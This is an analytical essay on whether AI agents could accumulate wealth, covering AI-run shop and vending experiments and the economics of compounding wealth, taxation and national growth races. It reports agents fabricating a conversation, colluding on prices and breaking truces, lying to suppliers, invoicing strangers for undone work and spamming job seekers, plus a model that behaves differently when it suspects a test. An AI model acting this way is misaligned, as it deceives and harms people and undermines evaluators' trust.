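Running a business for weeks is much harder than selling one bicycle. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work of restocking the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, but Claude did not know that the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

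The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

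Few of these mistakes were failures of reasoning in a narrow sense, since Claude could explain why the discount was a bad idea. Anthropic blames weak memory and poor tools, and suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant also made it too willing to do what customers asked. Similarly, in the Swedish data on chief executives, temperament counted for more than cognitive ability.

A similar trial at the *Wall Street Journal* also failed. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that these purchases ruined it. The newspaper's reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

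Andon Labs says its agents have since become much better. In an interview for *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said he doubted humans could run the office machine much better. By then Andon Labs had also put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. When the café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

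People still did the physical work in these businesses. At the San Francisco shop, the agent chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Petersson said the agents do better in simpler businesses. His company had an agent take orders from about 25 journalists at *Fortune* before a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before.

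Lichtenberg's article gives no profit figures for the shop or the café. The news site SFGate visited the San Francisco shop in September 2026 and, according to Slashdot's headline for SFGate's report, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The agents could carry out most of a manager's duties, but there is no good evidence that the shop or café could survive without Andon Labs' money.

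### Starting a business with real money

In late November 2026, Andon Labs gave agents the harder task of thinking of a business and making it profitable. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers could not get simply by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

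| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least, spending only $65 per business on advertising and applying the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude was the only model that made steady sales, mainly of energy reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes.

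Claude's five businesses together took in $698 and lost $1,013, so their costs came to about $1,700. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, while Faisal gives about 4 percent as typical for businesses run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and the businesses would have nearly broken even if the extra orders had cost little to fill. These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

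Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. A group of people working under the same rules would have been a better comparison than a general figure for clicks.

An earlier test with fewer rules had worse results. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue after 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

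The agents in that test spent about $360 on purchases, but running the models cost around $2,800, or $400 each. An AI agent that had to pay for its own computing would need to earn $400 every three days to keep running, and more than that to gradually out-accumulate humans.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations let testers watch an agent for much longer than three days. Petersson (2025) designed the first version of *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending business, partly to measure whether AI models can acquire capital, since many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on that ability. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. An agent would forget an order or misread a delivery date, and then rarely recover.

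In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the vending machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

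Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the table in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times the leading score. The estimate assumes a profit of about $206 a day for 302 days and is not based on a person's score in the simulation.

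The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, according to a straight line Andon Labs fitted to its results. At that pace, the leading model would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, although there is no particular reason to expect the pace to stay constant.

Both leading models multiplied their starting money more than thirtyfold in a simulated year. That rate can't be projected forward, because one vending machine can sell only so many drinks. An agent with $16,000 could not reinvest it all in the same machine and finish the next year with $500,000. It would have to find new sites or a different business, which the simulation does not test.

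Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. It recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as part of the test. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs says caution explains only part of the poor result. But an agent that suspects a test may behave differently when it believes the money is real, so its score may not show what it would earn outside the test.

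### Rivals at the same location

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents operate machines at the same place and can email, pay and trade with one another. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but not which ones.

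The agents soon tried to fix prices. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, describes one scheme. All the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break American competition law, but it later made similar proposals. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, reasoning in one of them that ignoring complaints carried no clear penalty. Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds.

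The agents could report misconduct to the simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. The July games therefore show how these models behaved when nobody enforced the rules, and are weaker evidence about markets with working courts and regulators.

The behaviour also changed within two months. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games in September in which none of the three newer models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, took about 21% off the prices it had paid and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. But lying was not necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score of any model in the solo version at the time.

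The agents made less money when they competed. The three September models averaged $34,200 when each ran a machine alone and $26,554, or 22 percent less, when they shared a location. They had to divide the customers and cut prices to attract them. If AI systems came to compete mainly with one another, some of the money they lost in price wars would go to their customers, who are people in these simulations.

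In one of the earlier runs, an agent tried to gain control over a competitor as well as take its sales. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5's plan to turn the competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices. Fable 5 came up with the plan itself while pursuing the goal Andon Labs had given it, but control over another party's supplies is still power in the ordinary sense.

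### Ordinary office work

Running a business takes many abilities at once, so a test of ordinary professional work is a useful comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. This suggests that a model can lead such an index without being as useful as a skilled employee, though Epoch AI is a small, specialised employer and models might do better at more routine jobs.

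The ranking of the leading models depends on what is measured. With real money, Fable 5.2 sold far more than GPT-6.2 Astra but also lost more. In the vending simulation, Fable 5.2 finished well behind GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Project Deal found a consistent advantage for the more capable model, but it compared Anthropic's strongest model with its smallest. Among leading models of similar general ability, caution, memory and willingness to spend seem to matter at least as much as that ability. This is a problem for the intelligence thesis only when the gap in ability is small, and the thesis is about very large gaps.

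### Earning for someone else

Project Deal and Epoch AI's test measure skill at a task, while the shops and vending machines measure whether an agent can keep a business going. An agent could excel at both and still accumulate nothing for itself. In each experiment, people supplied the starting money, paid for the computing and set the agent's goal. What the agents earned was either play money or the property of whoever ran the test or, in Project Deal, of the employees they represented.

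Anthropic raises the possibility of AI systems earning money for themselves in its account of Project Vend, saying that more intelligent and autonomous systems may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. An agent that cannot make a profit when told to is unlikely to make one in secret. A direct test would give an agent an unrelated job and check whether it set aside money or computing power for later, and whether it could keep them when its owner searched for them.

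The closest an AI system has come to buying something for itself was in Project Deal. An Anthropic employee told her Claude agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered a colleague's agent $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

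## How would a small advantage grow into most of the world's wealth?

AI systems that kept their earnings would start with almost none of the world's wealth, but compound growth could give them most of it if their wealth kept growing faster than people's for long enough. Whether AI systems could hold wealth at all is a separate question, but if they could, the growth advantage they would need is simple to calculate.

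### The arithmetic of shares

The growth gap, g, is the difference between the yearly growth rates of AI-held and human-held wealth. If the gap stays constant, the ratio of AI-held to human-held wealth after t years is

(ratio at the start) × e^(gt),

where e is about 2.718 and growth compounds continuously. Suppose AI systems hold 1 percent of the world's wealth, so that the ratio is 1 to 99. They reach parity when e^(gt) equals 99, which happens when gt is about 4.6. If AI-held wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than human-held wealth, parity takes 4.6 / 0.05, or about 92 years. At 20 points it takes 23 years. The table gives the number of years until AI systems hold half of all wealth.

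| Starting share | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 44 | 11 |
| 1% | 460 | 92 | 23 |
| 0.01% | 921 | 184 | 46 |

The gap in growth rates affects how soon AI systems would match human wealth much more than their starting share does. Halving the gap doubles the time needed, while the starting share would have to fall a hundredfold, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, to have the same effect. So even if people owned nearly everything at the start, AI systems would still reach parity, only later, unless they started with nothing and had no way to earn any money.

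The change would look slow for a long time. If AI-held wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, the AI share rises from 1 to 9 percent in the first 46 years, to 50 percent in the next 46, and to 91 percent in the 46 after that. If the two growth rates were 10 and 5 percent, human wealth would have grown about a hundredfold by the time humans became minority owners.

A constant gap for a century is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the gap begins at 5 points but halves every 20 years as people copy whatever gives AI systems their edge. AI systems' share of wealth would then level off at about 4 percent. The gap could also widen if larger fortunes earn higher returns.

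### Earning more or spending less

The wealth of an owner who lives off investments grows at their rate of return multiplied by the share of the return they reinvest. Suppose AI systems and people both earn 10 percent a year, but AI systems reinvest everything and people spend half. AI-held wealth then grows by 10 percent a year and human-held wealth by 5 percent, even if AI systems are no more intelligent than people. AI-held wealth could grow faster even if AI systems were worse investors. If they earned 8 percent and reinvested it all, while people earned 12 percent and spent half, AI-held wealth would grow 2 points faster. Starting from 1 percent of all wealth, it would equal human-held wealth in about 230 years.

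This makes the gradual route less dependent on superhuman ability. An ordinary investment fund whose trustees never paid anything out would grow richer relative to people in the same way.

AI systems also have to pay for electricity, repairs and computing, and in Bottleneck Labs' test those costs far exceeded what the agents earned. An AI system with a goal must also eventually spend resources on it. One that wanted paperclips would gain on people only while it put off making the paperclips.

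People might also spend a smaller part of their wealth as they grew richer. Someone who earns a 10 percent return and spends half of it spends 5 percent of their wealth each year. If their wealth rose a hundredfold and their spending only tenfold, they would spend half of one percent. The gap in growth rates due to spending would shrink from 5 percentage points to 0.5, and going from a 1 percent share to parity would take about 920 years instead of 92.

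Most people live mainly on wages, and what they save from wages adds to human wealth without needing any return on what they already own. If these savings came to 2 percent of human wealth each year, they would cut a 5-point gap to 3 points and lengthen the wait from 92 years to 153. The length of the wait therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep earning wages.

### Do markets favour accurate beliefs?

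Intelligence could still widen the gap by raising returns. Some economists have long argued that markets shift wealth towards accurate forecasters, which is called the market selection hypothesis. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out when this is true. They found that in complete markets, where traders can buy or sell a contract on every possible event, only the accuracy of traders' beliefs and their patience determine who survives in the long run.

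A trader's patience appears in the model as a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, satisfaction one round from now counts for 95 percent as much as satisfaction today. Relative entropy measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the trader gives it, relative entropy is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the outcomes, and it is zero only when the beliefs are exactly right. In their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

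survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy.

Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that the amount they can consume shrinks towards nothing.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and traders can buy tickets before each toss that pay out on heads or on tails. Ana believes the true figure, and Ben believes 50 percent. In the simplest version of the model, each divides their stake between the two tickets in proportion to these beliefs. If they are equally patient, Ana's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after each head and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after each tail. Ten tosses with six heads multiply it by about 1.22, a gain of about 2 percent a toss, which matches the relative entropy of Ben's beliefs, 0.0201. If they started equal, Ana would have about seven and a half times as much as Ben after a hundred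 tosses with sixty heads, although luck could easily hide her advantage over so short a run.

Now suppose that Ben is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.97 against Ana's 0.95. In this model, Ben spends 3 percent of his wealth each round and Ana spends 5 percent. Ana's index is ln(0.95), or −0.0513, and Ben's is ln(0.97) − 0.0201, or −0.0506. Because Ben's index is slightly higher, Ana's share of the wealth eventually shrinks toward zero, even though she is right about the coin. The gap is so small that it would take tens of thousands of tosses to distinguish its effect from luck, but it would be much larger if Ben were a little more patient.

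Ana's advantage would also shrink quickly if Ben became more accurate. If he put the chance of heads at 58 percent instead of 50, his error would be a fifth as large, but Ana would gain only about 0.08 percent a toss, a twenty-fourth as much. Superhuman forecasts would therefore bring large profits only where other traders were badly wrong. Ben could also improve his estimate by counting heads or paying for Ana's advice, as people might pay for advice from an AI system.

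Taking bold risks doesn't help in the long run either. Suppose Ana can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If she stakes everything on heads each time, she expects to gain 20 percent a toss, but the first tail ruins her. If she stakes a fifth of her wealth each time, it grows by about 2 percent a toss. The Kelly rule gives this stake, which makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. An AI system that predicts very well but bets too much could therefore end up with less wealth than a less accurate one that bets the right amount.

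### Where market selection fails

The result can fail in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley give an example with two equally patient buyers and a single investment that doubles their money each round. One buyer knows this, and the other wrongly believes that the investment triples their money. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2 percent in ten rounds. The accurate buyer could take the optimist's money with a contract that paid out if the optimist was wrong, but this market has no such contract. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that being right is not enough if nobody can bet on it, and much of the world's wealth, such as houses and family firms, is hard to bet against.

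Traders in the model's complete markets can also borrow against all their future income, which most people can't do. Someone with a steady income can therefore still end up with almost nothing by promising it all to others. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that limits on borrowing and trading can leave people better off when they disagree about the future. Two people who disagree about a coin's odds will both welcome a bet on it, although at least one is mistaken. Laws that stopped people from betting away their future incomes would protect them from a better forecaster even if they never learned to forecast well.

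The theorem also assumes an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley show that in a fast-growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly the benefit of consuming more declines as consumption rises. People who expect to be rich later, and who get little from each extra luxury, have less reason to save now. An AI system that could always use more resources for its goal would keep saving, and could outlast people who were equally patient and better informed.

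### Why accumulation has limited itself so far

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why the thriftiest families do not already own everything, if patient owners pull ahead. It reconsiders the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to rise without limit until a war, heavy taxes or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

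Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, has needed people to work it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulated more machines, returns on capital fell and wages rose. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners instead of workers, has fluctuated between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries.

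The strength of this effect depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income and capital per worker rises sixteenfold. Capital's share falls to about 3 percent if σ is 0.5, but rises to two-thirds if σ is 2. The share rises only when σ is above 1. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes, and owners can keep accumulating capital without it becoming nearly useless for lack of workers.

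Most evidence suggests that capital does not replace labour easily enough for capital's share of income to rise as it accumulates. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour has been scarce. And if machines could have multiplied without workers, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Piketty points to contrary evidence from Britain and France, where capital's share of income fell in the mid-twentieth century even though capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation and the treatment of housing in the figures could explain the fall.

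Full automation would remove the limit. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that capital is abundant and that machines can make every product or a close substitute for it. Machines could then do all the work, including building and running other machines, so an extra robot would not require an extra worker. Returns would stay high as robots multiplied, and nearly all income would go to their owners. People might still work, and might even earn very high wages, but production would not depend on their work. If a few important tasks still required people, however, spending would shift towards those tasks and labour's share of income could rise.

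### Who would end up owning everything?

Wages have also allowed people without wealth to catch up. Young people save from their pay, and poor countries grow quickly by importing machines for workers who have few. Trammell and Patel expect both to stop once labour is no longer scarce. A family that spent its fortune would then have almost no way to earn it back.

If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided disasters, inequality would be extreme but stable. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would be about 0.95, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), compared with 0.42 in the United States today. But the gaps would keep widening, because some people save more than others and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to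 small ones. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would go to those who began richest, saved most, took risks in roughly the way the Kelly rule recommends, and bound their heirs to do the same.

All the owners in this story are people, or trusts and foundations that people set up. AI systems choose the investments and start the companies, but they are part of the capital these owners hold. On its own, the essay is an argument that a few people would own almost everything, and it does not imply that AI systems would.

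Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted. If AI systems could own capital, he argues, those instructed to seek the best returns would get them and end up controlling all capital. Trammell and Patel's own reasoning gives this some support. An AI system could be extremely patient and could use a formula to decide how much risk to take, and they say that AI systems may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. Of the advantages they list, AI systems would lack only initial wealth, and starting with a small share delays parity much less than one might expect.

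If the best investments are open only to the very rich, AI systems that start with little money would earn lower returns than wealthy people do, and people's wealth would grow faster at first. The AI systems would have to find profitable work that did not need much capital.

People could also protect their share by owning a slice of everything. Someone whose fund holds all the world's companies earns the average return, however clever other investors are, and falls behind only by spending. A commenter on the essay argues that this would not work, because rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know which were valuable before any fund could buy in. Suppose a quarter of the world's capital was new, AI-owned and returning 30 percent a year, while the funds people could buy returned 10 percent. Even people who reinvested all their returns would earn 20 percentage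 points a year less than AI systems earned on the new capital. If funds could buy into the new companies early, most of that gap would close.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026), Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, doubts that capital would take all income. He calls that outcome a knife-edge and says labour's share can reach zero in only two ways. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people, with no task left at which people have even a comparative advantage, or capital is a gross substitute for labour and grows without limit, so that wages become a tiny share of total income.

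For capital to grow without limit, the return on the next machine must always cover the machine's loss of value plus the reward savers require for waiting. Albrecht points out that fast progress makes this harder by making last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the next machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might then settle at 70 or 80 percent.

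This is a good objection to a claim about all income, but it is weaker against the gradual route. Even if total capital stops growing, its ownership can keep changing, because patient owners go on buying while others sell to pay for their spending. In Blume and Easley's theorem, some traders vanish even though the economy never grows beyond a fixed size. People would still earn wages in Albrecht's scenario, though. If capital's share stopped at 80 percent, they would receive a fifth of all income even if AI systems owned every machine.

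Other critics argue that labour will keep its value because people want some things from other people, such as concerts and sport. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, concedes that this could happen even if the preference is mild. He describes someone whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human-made ones only up to one. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending rises from about 20 percent when K is 3 to about 99 percent when K is 10, because by then the person has nearly all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give and would pay almost nothing for more of them.

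Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, because machines would keep inventing new products and so keep raising the limit on what they could provide. He writes that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend almost everything on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, so a person with much better entertainment available might not attend a human concert even if it were free.

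With some spending, no amount is enough, because the purpose is to be ahead of somebody else. Trammell's examples include weapons, hacking, lawsuits and competition over wealth itself. In the gradual route, spending on a contest for control would be of this kind. The argument about concerts also assumes that owners like concerts. As wealth moved to owners who only wanted to invest, whether people or AI systems, demand for human performers would fall.

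### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high global tax on capital, with steeper rates for larger fortunes. They think redistribution could become easier in one respect, because a society that no longer needed people's work would not have to reward them for it. They accept that the tax would discourage saving, and that this would do more harm than it does now because saving would drive growth. They would still impose it if the aim is to limit inequality, because they see essentially no other way to do so.

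Albrecht replies that workers would pay for the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. With a 50 percent tax on returns, a machine must earn 8 percent before tax, so companies install fewer machines, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. He adds that the conditions that make capital grow explosively, such as savers supplying unlimited funds at a fixed return, also let owners pass the tax on to workers. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still choose not to save.

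His objection is strongest during a long transition in which most people live on wages. It weakens as wages become a small part of income, and he does not count what people might receive from the revenue. Zvi makes the related point that in an economy this rich, even a very small tax could pay for a lot of consumption, if a government could still collect it.

Some economists would prefer to tax consumption. Tom Holden, whose view Zvi reports, argues that inequality in consumption is what matters, and that taking capital reduces investment. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that in a simple model of an automated economy, a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would cause no inefficiency. But the tax would not stop a few owners from ending up with all the capital.

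If some owners were AI systems, the choice of tax would matter even more. Zvi points out that a consumption tax falls on people but not on AI systems that only invest. Inheritance taxes, which Trammell and Patel also recommend, would never apply to owners that don't die. A land tax would reach AI owners, but it cannot raise more than land and other natural resources earn, which is currently about 5 percent of income. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate, like the 5 percent of assets that US foundations must spend each year. This would directly limit the advantage an AI system gets from being patient, though Zvi objects that it could cause enormous waste.

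A wealth tax can offset the gap between the growth rates of AI and human wealth. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at a flat yearly rate and gives the revenue to people, who reinvest it. If the tax does not change the gap in growth rates before taxes and payments, the human share of wealth settles at the tax rate divided by that gap. It settles because AI systems pay more relative to what people own as they grow richer. With a gap of 5 percentage points, a 1 percent tax would hold the human share at 20 percent, and a 2.5 percent tax would hold it at half. With a gap of 20 points, the 2.5 percent tax would preserve only an eighth. If people spent the money instead, the gap would remain and their share would keep falling.

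Collecting the tax could be harder than choosing the rate, because owners can escape a national tax by putting their new investment in another country. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all returns in the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country holds twice as much of the money as the other after about a decade. At a 100 percent return, it takes less than a year. Governments can pressure tax havens today partly because most havens have small economies, but a haven full of factories that build more factories might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

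## When does an early lead last, and when do rivals catch up?

A constant gap between two growth rates is the simplest case, but the gap could widen if the leader grows faster as it gets larger, or close if rivals copy whatever gave the leader its edge. Economists have studied both possibilities for countries competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the work people can do. They didn't design their models for a contest between AI systems and people, but some of the reasoning still applies.

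### Growth that speeds up with size

Under full automation, an economy could keep adding machines without running short of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. A larger economy would produce more ideas, which everyone could use, so doubling the number of machines and workers, human or AI, would more than double output.

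The size of the effect depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a US estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If doubling the number of workers and machines would otherwise exactly double output, this gain would raise it to about two and a half times its original level. Growth would still accelerate if the extra workers and machines alone raised output by only a little over 60 percent.

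Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance this century of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Regulation or shortages of land or energy could prevent it. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what accelerating growth would do to the balance between countries. He illustrates it with the equation

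Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is an economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.01, and two economies start at sizes 1 and 0.5. After 50 years, the larger has grown to 2 and the smaller to about 0.67, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After 90 years, their sizes are 10 and about 0.91, and the ratio is 11. The larger economy would become infinite in year 100, so the equation must fail before then. But Davidson thinks a leader could end up with nearly all of world output if growth became fast enough to double output every couple of years.

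His equation describes a steep acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures suggest that doubling an economy's size would raise its growth rate by roughly a quarter instead of doubling it. On that assumption, by the time the larger economy had grown tenfold, it would be three to four times the size of the smaller one instead of eleven times.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Because countries trade, a country's growth may depend on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its growth depended only on its own size, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to pull away. He thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar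 change would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A leader would also depend on products that only other countries make. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He does not find this objection convincing, because fast growth would soon make up the loss. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. A leader could also decouple gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

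Members of a bloc might hesitate to leave others behind because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding promises might hold the bloc together. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop part of it from breaking away.

He finds one objection fairly convincing, which is technological diffusion from leaders to followers. The leader has to do the hard work of discovery, while followers can buy, copy or steal the results. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing to answer. Customers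 who buy access to a model can train their own model on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

Stopping diffusion would be expensive as well as difficult. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, so the robots and much of the practical knowledge would end up in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales.

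Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending existing export controls on AI chips. He sets aside military responses, although rivals might well use force before they became economically irrelevant.

A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's energy would keep that share of the energy even after others caught up with its technology. A country with 60 percent of output could also take 90 percent of the energy if going into space first gave it a large enough advantage, but Davidson leaves open how large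 that advantage would be.

### How far behind are the followers in AI?

AI capabilities currently spread quickly from leaders to followers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show roughly what followers can get without a leader's permission. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is longer in some areas, such as hacking, where it was six to seven months in October 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

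Some of these figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results probably reflect the gap more accurately.

A constant lag in time can also hide a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. The leading models have been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If they doubled it every 1.1 months, the same lag would mean tasks 16 times as long. Open models have recently improved faster than closed ones on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months.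 If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year. But the average lag that Epoch AI measured grew slightly over the seven months to May 2026, so it is too early to expect that.

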